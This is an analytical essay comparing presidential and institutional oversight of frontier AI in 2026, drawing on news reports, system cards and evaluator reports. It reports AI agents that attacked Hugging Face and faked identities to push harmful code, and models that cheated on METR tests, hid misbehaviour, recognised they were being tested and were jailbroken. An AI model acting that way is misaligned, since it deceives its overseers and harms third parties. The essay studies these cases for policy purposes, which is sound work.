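# Can a leader's own judgement oversee AI? Personal and institutional governance compared

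## What have political leaders claimed about overseeing AI themselves?

Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what AI systems and their developers do, setting limits on it, and enforcing those limits. Under personal oversight, a leader relies on their own intelligence or judgement to do this. They hear of a problem, decide what to do and give the order. Under institutional oversight, the work is done by permanent bodies with defined duties, expert staff, procedures and legal powers, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Every government mixes the two, since presidents and prime ministers appoint the people who run agencies and sometimes overrule them. The dispute is about how far a leader's judgement can replace the agencies.

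Oversight matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question or draft a contract. Developers also run these models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own and take actions on computers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the companies that build frontier models.

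### The post of 14 September 2026

On Monday 14 September 2026, US President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that the "only control or 'guardrails'" AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one "in spades". ("Guardrails" is political shorthand for limits on AI and the companies that make it.) Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that this was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules.

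Many of those calls came from people inside the industry. The week before, Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, had publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. *Trump Claims the Only AI "Guardrail" Needed Is Himself* (Walker, 2026) reports the estimate as a 10 percent chance. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay asking for slower development. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he asked for this because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

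Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed Amodei's plan at once. How much government involvement they wanted is less clear. ABC News described all three men as seeking greater government oversight. But Altman named international coordination as the task the companies would need the government's help with, and Walker expected any slowdown to be self-regulation, with developers setting and checking their own rules and facing no legal penalty for breaking them.

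Trump replied in several posts, which The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), an Australian news report, quotes most fully. Straight after the line about the president, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He claimed that his administration had used this power to stop AI "people" such as Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things, and would continue to do so. ABC News recalls two episodes he may have been referring to. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models.

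He also wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and Walker quotes a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. Leakers are an odd inclusion in that list, because any government has to learn much of what it knows about trouble inside an AI company from current and former employees. A president who relies on his own judgement depends on their disclosures even more than an agency with inspectors would.

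Later that day Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His question has some merit, because established firms sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But Trump assumed that the rules would ruin the people asking for them, and a warning should normally be taken more seriously when it goes against the speaker's own interest.

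Stan (2026) pointed out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that two factual claims in the same post had no visible support. Trump wrote that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had "just announced" that his government would put no obstacles before AI, but did not mention where Xi had said this. He also wrote that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Google had announced €13 billion for four Finnish data centre sites, but Trump cited no statement by the company about permits. Unsupported claims like these would matter little in an ordinary political post, but they matter more if the president is to be the only safeguard, because he then has to get the facts right and nobody else has the job of correcting him.

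Reactions split mostly along party lines. Stan reported that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. The split illustrates the difference between personal and institutional oversight, because an act of Congress would bind the companies whoever was president. On the same Monday, Microsoft chose self-regulation, publishing a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown.

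Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a podcast interview, and the two agreed on speakerphone that there was too much alarm about AI. Nvidia's chips are in heavy demand for data centres, and technology stocks had slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out. Altman had met Trump the week before at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, according to an anonymous source in the ABC News report. Although it is not improper for a president to talk to chief executives, anyone who can reach the president has a chance to shape oversight when it is personal, and the people with the best access here were running the companies in question.

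### Before and after the post

ABC News traces the attitude to a line from Trump's 2016 campaign, "I alone can fix it". He has wavered, though, on whether AI needs rules. In early July he told CNBC that "you need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible" (Subramanian, *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but 'as little as possible'*). On 13 September, one day before the post, he complained of "negative forces" whose predictions, he said, would not come true. Duster (2026) reports in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that he was still not against some guardrails.

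Then, on Saturday 19 September, Trump announced an "AI Force" and the job of AI "czar", Washington's word for an official who coordinates policy on one subject across the government. *Trump announces creation of 'AI Force'* (Earle, 2026) quotes him as writing that the government would not hinder the industry but would "cherish it, help it, and watch over it". The government would also be "looking for BAD", which he wrote it would do "very easily, with our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" (Clarke, 2026, *'Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!' Trump announces 'AI Force'*). He also mentioned intelligence again, this time as a requirement for the czar's job, for which "only High I.Q. individuals" need apply.

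Trump modelled the AI Force on the Space Force, a military branch created during his first term. This is an odd precedent for someone who thinks a smart president is enough, because Congress established the Space Force by statute in 2019, and its ranks, budget and chain of command will outlast any president. Curi (2026), in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*, reported that the AI Force announcement surprised Trump's own advisers, and that far fewer federal employees work solely on AI than had worked in the space-related roles that the Space Force could draw on. Curi's sources expected the czar to be a seasoned surrogate with Silicon Valley ties who could lead an "AI rebranding effort", which is closer to public relations than to oversight.

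Curi also describes a practical obstacle to choosing an overseer for intelligence alone. Many of the likely candidates had worked in technology investment or held stakes in private companies, and federal law bars special government employees, who are temporary officials, from taking part "personally and substantially" in matters where they have a financial interest. Requirements to sell holdings could rule out anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI, both of which were preparing to go public. The people who know frontier models best therefore often have a financial stake in them, and conflict-of-interest rules exist because intelligence doesn't stop such a stake from influencing someone's judgement. Trump announced his AI czar on 4 October, along with a new name, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Chen (2026) in *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

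Trump softened his tone in a "60 Minutes" interview that CBS published on 8 November. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, and he was open to working on them with Democrats, so long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) contrasted this with his earlier preference for letting technology companies police themselves, and added that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. He also said, incorrectly, that China had no such restrictions. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and registration for some services open to the public.

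In the same interview, Trump gave what may be the most concrete description so far of personal oversight of AI in practice. He said that somebody had reported a leader at a major AI company to "us" for "doing something bad with AI", that "we" called the person and warned them about jail, and that the person's behaviour then changed. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026) notes that he did not identify the person, the company or the caller, and calls the account unverified.

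Assuming his account is accurate, the method is fast and costs almost nothing, and a chief executive is likely to take such a call seriously. But it works only if someone notices the bad conduct and reports it, the report reaches the right person, and the conduct is a crime, since otherwise the threat is empty. It also produces no published finding from which other companies could learn what conduct is unacceptable, and outsiders cannot check whether the behaviour changed or whether it was dangerous in the first place.

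### What the claim could mean

The sentence about a "High IQ" president can be read as three different claims, and a fact that disproves one may not disprove the others.

Taken literally, Trump's claim means that a clever enough leader needs no rules. He wrote that AI needs "only" a strong and intelligent president, and did not mention advice, staff or law. He made this claim about presidents in general, and added separately that America has such a president. The safeguard would therefore disappear as soon as voters chose someone weaker or less intelligent. Trump's own term ends in January 2029, so anyone who accepts the claim should be worried about the 2028 presidential election.

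The claim holds only if high general intelligence makes a person a good judge of technical risk, the facts about a new model reach the president in time, and the president has hours to spend on them. The first condition is a question for psychologists, and there is research on it. Trump himself does not seem to have held this view for long. He had allowed for some guardrails the day before he made the claim, he announced a new body and a new official five days after it, and by November he again did not mind guardrails.

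Overall, Trump's words best support a more modest claim, that a capable leader with existing powers needs no new ones. He said this on 14 September, next to the famous line, and again on 19 September, when he pointed to the existing justice system. In November he illustrated it with the story about jail. It also fits his dislike of new restrictions, which he explained by citing China as a reason in July, September and November.

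On this reading the president's IQ hardly matters. Criminal statutes, regulators and courts are institutions, and a president of average intelligence with good lawyers could use them just as well. It matters more what the existing powers cover and when they apply. Criminal law mostly acts after the harm is done, and it generally requires a person with a guilty state of mind. If a swarm of agents breaks into another company's computers against its operators' instructions, it is not obvious whom a prosecutor should charge. The power to punish also does not reveal what an unreleased model can do. However, the temporary ban on an Anthropic model suggests that the government can restrict a developer without new legislation from Congress. American companies sold aircraft and medicines before a specialised federal regulator oversaw either, so the histories of both industries show what the courts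 and the criminal law failed to do without one. Nuclear power offers no such comparison, because Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, before there was a civilian industry to oversee.

On the last reading, expert bodies may test and advise, but the elected leader should have the final word. Trump's posts support this view only by implication. He did not discuss what should happen when a president and a panel of experts disagree, although a czar whom he picks himself and a Force that he announces without telling his advisers both suggest this view. A thoughtful defender of presidential control would probably still choose this version, because it does not require believing that anyone is a genius, and because voters can remove a president but not a panel of engineers. Someone could accept every finding about the limits of individual judgement, want a large and expert AI agency,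 and still hold that the president should be able to overrule it. Showing that expert agencies do good work would therefore not refute this view. The record of what happened when leaders overruled their experts could, but it would not settle the question of value about who ought to decide when the experts themselves are unsure.

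## What does overseeing advanced AI involve?

Whoever makes the final decision about an AI model must rely on other people to establish the facts. This work divides into seven tasks, each needing a different mix of knowledge, access and legal power.

| Task | Knowledge | Access | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information from developers | Enough machine learning to know what to ask for and to notice gaps in the answer | Unreleased models, internal test results, staff | Power to demand models and documents, with penalties for refusing or lying |
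| Testing models | Software engineering, plus specialist knowledge of hacking, biology and other dangerous subjects | The model with and without its safeguards, its written reasoning, secure computers | A right to test before release |
| Setting a standard | How much ability makes serious harm likely | Results from many models and companies | Authority to make binding rules |
| Deciding on release | What the tests can and cannot establish, and who would benefit from the model | The full evidence, including dissenting views | Power to refuse, delay or attach conditions |
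| Enforcing the decision | How to tell whether a company has changed the model or weakened its safeguards | The running service and its logs | Fines, withdrawal orders, court action |
| Investigating incidents | Computer forensics and how developers train models | Transcripts, training data, staff, the models involved | Power to compel testimony and preserve evidence |
| Keeping a record for successors | Test methods, in enough detail to repeat them | Past results and raw data | A duty to keep and publish records, with protection for trade secrets |

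Outside testers today mostly lack the powers in the last column and work with what developers agree to show them, which is sometimes a lot. METR is an independent research organisation that measures what AI models can do. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers.

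But a company can also refuse to let a government test its model before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported from a Financial Times story that Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it declined to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. A few weeks earlier, AISI had disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. In one run, an agent invented false identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The episode is good evidence that testing a dangerous model requires a secure facility and people who know how to run one. We can't infer much about ordinary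 use from it, because AISI had enabled internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards for the test. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards, which may or may not explain its refusal.

Setting a standard is hard because a test score means little until someone decides how high is too high. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels such as High and Critical and requires stronger safeguards at each. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model predicts how mutations affect how a human protein works, a harmless stand-in for skills that could help someone design a pathogen. OpenAI says choosing a threshold for this test is difficult. It provisionally chose 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. If specialists could offer only a provisional number, a leader without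 their training would have even less basis for choosing one.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired several because recent models solve nearly everything in them. It also dropped a protein test, partly because some versions of the model had used a label in the test's files to work out how many answers were right. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos 5. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to make novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

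A decision about release also comes too late to prevent some dangers. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and evaluation, which happen before any customer sees a model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while its agents were carrying it out. The company has since added monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the work. An outside enforcer would need a way to check that this monitoring is switched on.

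The inquiry into that attack was small. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three investigators working at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Although OpenAI was the company under investigation, it chose the dates they examined, 7 to 13 July, and its own 37-page report covered what came before and after. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR wants far more for future inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. An agency could get most of this only with a legal power to demand it.

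Overseeing advanced AI involves keeping records, a task that a leader who works by instinct is the most likely to skip. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has tested more than 30 models since November 2023, but it shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies until it published its first public trends report in December 2025. Officials who arrive later can still look up those results, but they may find no record of a warning that a president delivered by telephone.

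### One evaluation, step by step

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, in the summer of 2026. The company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, lists many outside testers. Four private firms began attacking the safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month. METR measured the model's skill at software and research. AISI and the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability, and AISI and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, looked for sabotage and scheming.

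OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual refusals, the raw chains of thought, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

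METR next tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is METR's main yardstick, defined as the length of task (counted in the hours a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. The model's cheating spoiled the measurement. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

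METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be informative. METR considers none of these figures robust.

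METR still had to reach a conclusion after its own test gave no clear answer. It judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The most important finding therefore depended on the company's own numbers and METR's judgement of them.

The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI offered a milder explanation for the cheating, suggesting that the model is more persistent and better at following instructions, which sometimes leads it to exceed the limits of a task. Both explanations could be true, and a leader who saw only the number of incidents could not choose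 between them.

AISI's results were clearer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly protected networks once given access, though the simulations are simpler than real networks. AISI also found no confirmed case of the model sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. But the model occasionally identified the situation as a test, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside one.

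Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it was probably in a test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate could mean that the newer model detects tests less often, or that it detects them but does not mention it.

OpenAI also tested the model's safeguards, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A single GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, would need about 80 years to do that much work. AISI still found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of hacking request in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

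OpenAI released the model anyway. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential report more detailed than the public card, and the company determined that the safeguards were sufficient. At the US government's request, the launch on 26 June began as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The full system card followed on 9 July, by which time the models were broadly available.

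OpenAI had a serious argument for going ahead. Its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at using them in real attacks, so wide access would help defenders while that advantage lasted. No test can determine whether this benefit outweighs the risk from the next jailbreak, so someone had to make a judgement, and in this case the company made it.

### Why experts disagreed about Mythos

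Testers broadly agreed about GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Mythos Preview divided people who had all seen good evidence. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it claimed a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It considered the model dangerous enough to restrict, and launched the $100 million-plus Project Glasswing to help selected organisations secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many of the same tests and had been released without catastrophe.

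Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each cyber skill separately. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

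The sceptics had some evidence for their comparison. Two versions of Mythos Preview were in circulation, and some of the published scores came from an early one that really was close to GPT-5.5. On several tests, both models also scored close to the maximum, which hid the gap between them until harder tests came out. An honest and competent adviser who gave a briefing in the first weeks could therefore have got the answer wrong.

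The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker, though it looks more dramatic. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded, and the total was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and more searching finds more flaws with any tool. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

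The best check comes from curl, widely used software that its maintainers had reportedly already searched with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl is a single, unusually well-inspected project, so this result doesn't show that the model adds little elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws was real, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. It thought the model's advantage in finding flaws lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter.

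If a model mainly makes software flaws easier to exploit, the urgent job is to repair known flaws faster. If it also finds far more flaws than before, software maintainers will need help just to sort through them. A leader who hears only that the model is "dangerous" or "overhyped" can't tell which problem to spend money on.

Even a single test result can depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a more alarming result. The simulation also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI could not say whether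 the model would succeed against a well-defended system. In later work, AISI found that raising such limits changes how fast the whole field seems to be advancing, and it detected cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### The work in hours

A leader who spent five hours a week on AI would spend 260 hours a year on it. Ten testers working four 40-hour weeks on one model would spend 1,600 hours, which would take the leader a little over six years.

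The four-week assumption matches the assessment period of METR's risk report, which ran from 16 February to 16 March, although that assessment covered four companies rather than one model. The firms that attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards had more than four weeks. The ten testers and the leader's five hours are illustrative, and METR doesn't state how many people or hours it spent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The gap widens over a year. AISI's total of more than 30 models in about two years is roughly 15 a year. At 1,600 hours each, they would take 24,000 hours, about 92 times what the leader has. AISI surely spent less on some of them, but one person could keep up only if the estimate were nearly a hundred times too high.

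Investigating incidents also takes time. If all three investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked eight hours on each of their six days at OpenAI, they spent 144 hours there, more than half of the leader's year. They then wrote a 91-page analysis.

Automation reduces the need for experts less than one might hope, because someone still has to judge what test results mean. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked with almost no human guidance for 29 hours and broke into a web browser. The company's experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so the result meant less than it appeared to. They set the model to work on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

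A diligent leader could read AI companies' accounts of their own products, but would then have no time left to check them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the online forum LessWrong, mentions one such account, a system card of more than 200 pages. At an assumed three minutes a page, 200 pages take ten hours, so the leader could read 26 such documents a year by doing nothing else about AI.

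### Who hires the testers, and who can overrule them

Defenders of personal oversight can fairly reply that a leader wouldn't do the testing themselves. Presidents appoint people to inspect bridges and audit banks, then hear the results and decide. If a leader oversaw AI the same way, 260 hours a year would allow about 17 hours for each of 15 models, which is plenty of time to hear a well-prepared case and question the people who prepared it.

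However, the reply is inconsistent with the claim that AI needs only a strong and smart president, because someone also has to employ the testers, obtain the models and build secure places to run them. The team would also need to be more permanent than the reply may suggest. Testers get better with practice, so a president who assembled a team only when a model looked worrying would get beginners. OpenAI prefers outside firms that have worked on many of its launches because they already know its systems.

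Both sides can accept that oversight requires staff and expertise and still disagree about who should appoint the experts. Someone briefing a president on Mythos Preview could accurately open with either the 262 percent rise in recorded flaws or the single minor flaw in curl. Advisers who owe their jobs to a president who has called the danger a hoax have a reason to open with the curl flaw. An agency independent of the president would not have that incentive, but it would have a reason to open with the 262 percent rise if its budget grew with public alarm.

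They can also disagree about who may overrule the experts. The GPT-5.6 release is the best argument for presidential control, because AISI's skill at finding jailbreaks did not qualify it to decide how much risk the public should accept in exchange for better cyber defence. That is a political choice, and an elected leader has a stronger claim to make it than either AISI or OpenAI. But a leader who overrules the experts on whether jailbreaks exist is usually making a mistake.

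Oversight also involves rules about what testers can publish and how a leader can overrule them. OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions, and a president with full control over government testers could block theirs. A law could let testers publish their findings anyway, except for genuine secrets, require the president to give written reasons for overruling them, and make both documents available to the next administration. Without such a record, nobody could tell afterwards whether a leader had judged AI well or had just been lucky.

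## How has presidential oversight of AI worked in the United States so far?

Trump wrote in September that his administration had stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing bad things, but he gave no examples. The public record up to December 2026 has one clear case in which the federal government made a company withdraw frontier models, and the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. The case is a good test of the claim that a capable president needs no new powers, because the government got much of what it wanted by using a law poorly suited to the purpose.

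### The order that took Fable 5 offline

At the start of his second term, in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. He signed a replacement on 2 June 2026, 17 months later according to PPC Land (2026). Under the new order, developers may choose to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release.

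Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. Trump postponed that version in May. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI czar David Sacks spoke with him around the time he made that decision. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the lead over China.

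On 12 June, ten days after the June order, which relied more on voluntary cooperation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. These are versions of the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations. The requirement applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

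Export law lets the government move this fast. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for some transaction. The duty begins at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation requires. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions that Lutnick's letter relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

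The second provision can't easily justify a ban on every foreigner, including Canadians. More basically, using a model may not be an export at all. A user sends a prompt and receives a reply, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department itself said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would hardly be needed if the law already covered it.

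The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he argued that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use restricted items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. But he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models as a whole rather than particular answers. He also thought Congress would have to write a proper framework if the government wanted to switch frontier models on and off. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce lifted it a week later.

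Even if the order was lawful, it cut off American users only because the company could not check its users' nationality. With such checks, the company would have kept serving every US citizen, and the order would not have stopped an American from using the model to attack an American hospital.

The facts behind the order are as disputed as the law. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique the company had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic also complained that officials had given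 it only verbal evidence.

A published government assessment would have been the obvious way to choose between the two accounts, since both come from interested parties. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing office. But S&P Global (2026) also reports that he admitted the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said the rules don't require them to approve an "is informed" letter.

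### How the models came back

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes him as having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

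In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce kept the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The company also said it would give federal authorities new models to test before release, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. These are real gains for oversight, and the government won them in 18 days without any new law. A defender of presidential control could fairly point out that Congress rarely acts that quickly.

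However, the same speed made the policy hard to predict. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises this volatility and points out that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. At the July hearing, the Democrat Gregory Meeks complained that major policy now arrived in private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that Congress writes into law.

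It was also unclear who was in charge. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave, as was one of the two main architects of the administration's AI policy. Permanent agencies also have disputes over authority, but a company with a safety warning would know which office to contact.

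### Requests, labels and subpoenas

At the hearing, the Democrat Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. This may be the best argument that existing powers are enough, because the government doesn't need a perfect legal case if the threat of another letter makes companies cooperate. There is some evidence that it does. Fortune (2026) describes the government's request that OpenAI limit its June launch of GPT-5.6 as pressure. OpenAI complied, so no court had to decide what the government could have done if the company had refused.

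But a threat works only while companies believe it, and Trump has since given them reasons to doubt this one. He called the danger a hoax in September and promised later that month that he would "never stifle" the technology. A developer that wanted to release a risky model in October could reasonably have guessed that it would not receive a letter.

Another weakness of the voluntary process is that some developers may not know what they would be volunteering for. In August, officials briefed a handful of technology firms and said they would not publish the framework for reviewing models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms left out of the briefing might also stay out of the reviews.

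The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits Trump's claim badly. After Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never before given to an American firm. A national security directive on 5 June also required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their tools. The government was punishing a company for keeping a limit on AI, which is close to the opposite of stopping it from doing something dangerous, though one can reasonably argue that a contractor shouldn't dictate military policy.

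The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a firmer legal basis for demanding information. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry it had begun that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

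An FTC subpoena is the nearest thing in the federal record to a compulsory inspection, because a company must comply with it. But the FTC's power covers unfair and deceptive business practices, and a dangerous model may involve neither. A developer that warned everyone about the risks before releasing a model, for example, might be hard to accuse of deception.

None of these measures prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July, before there was any release for Commerce to block. In November, California sued OpenAI for losing control of its AI in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026).

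### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after the post about a strong and smart president, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It does not list Microsoft or Amazon.

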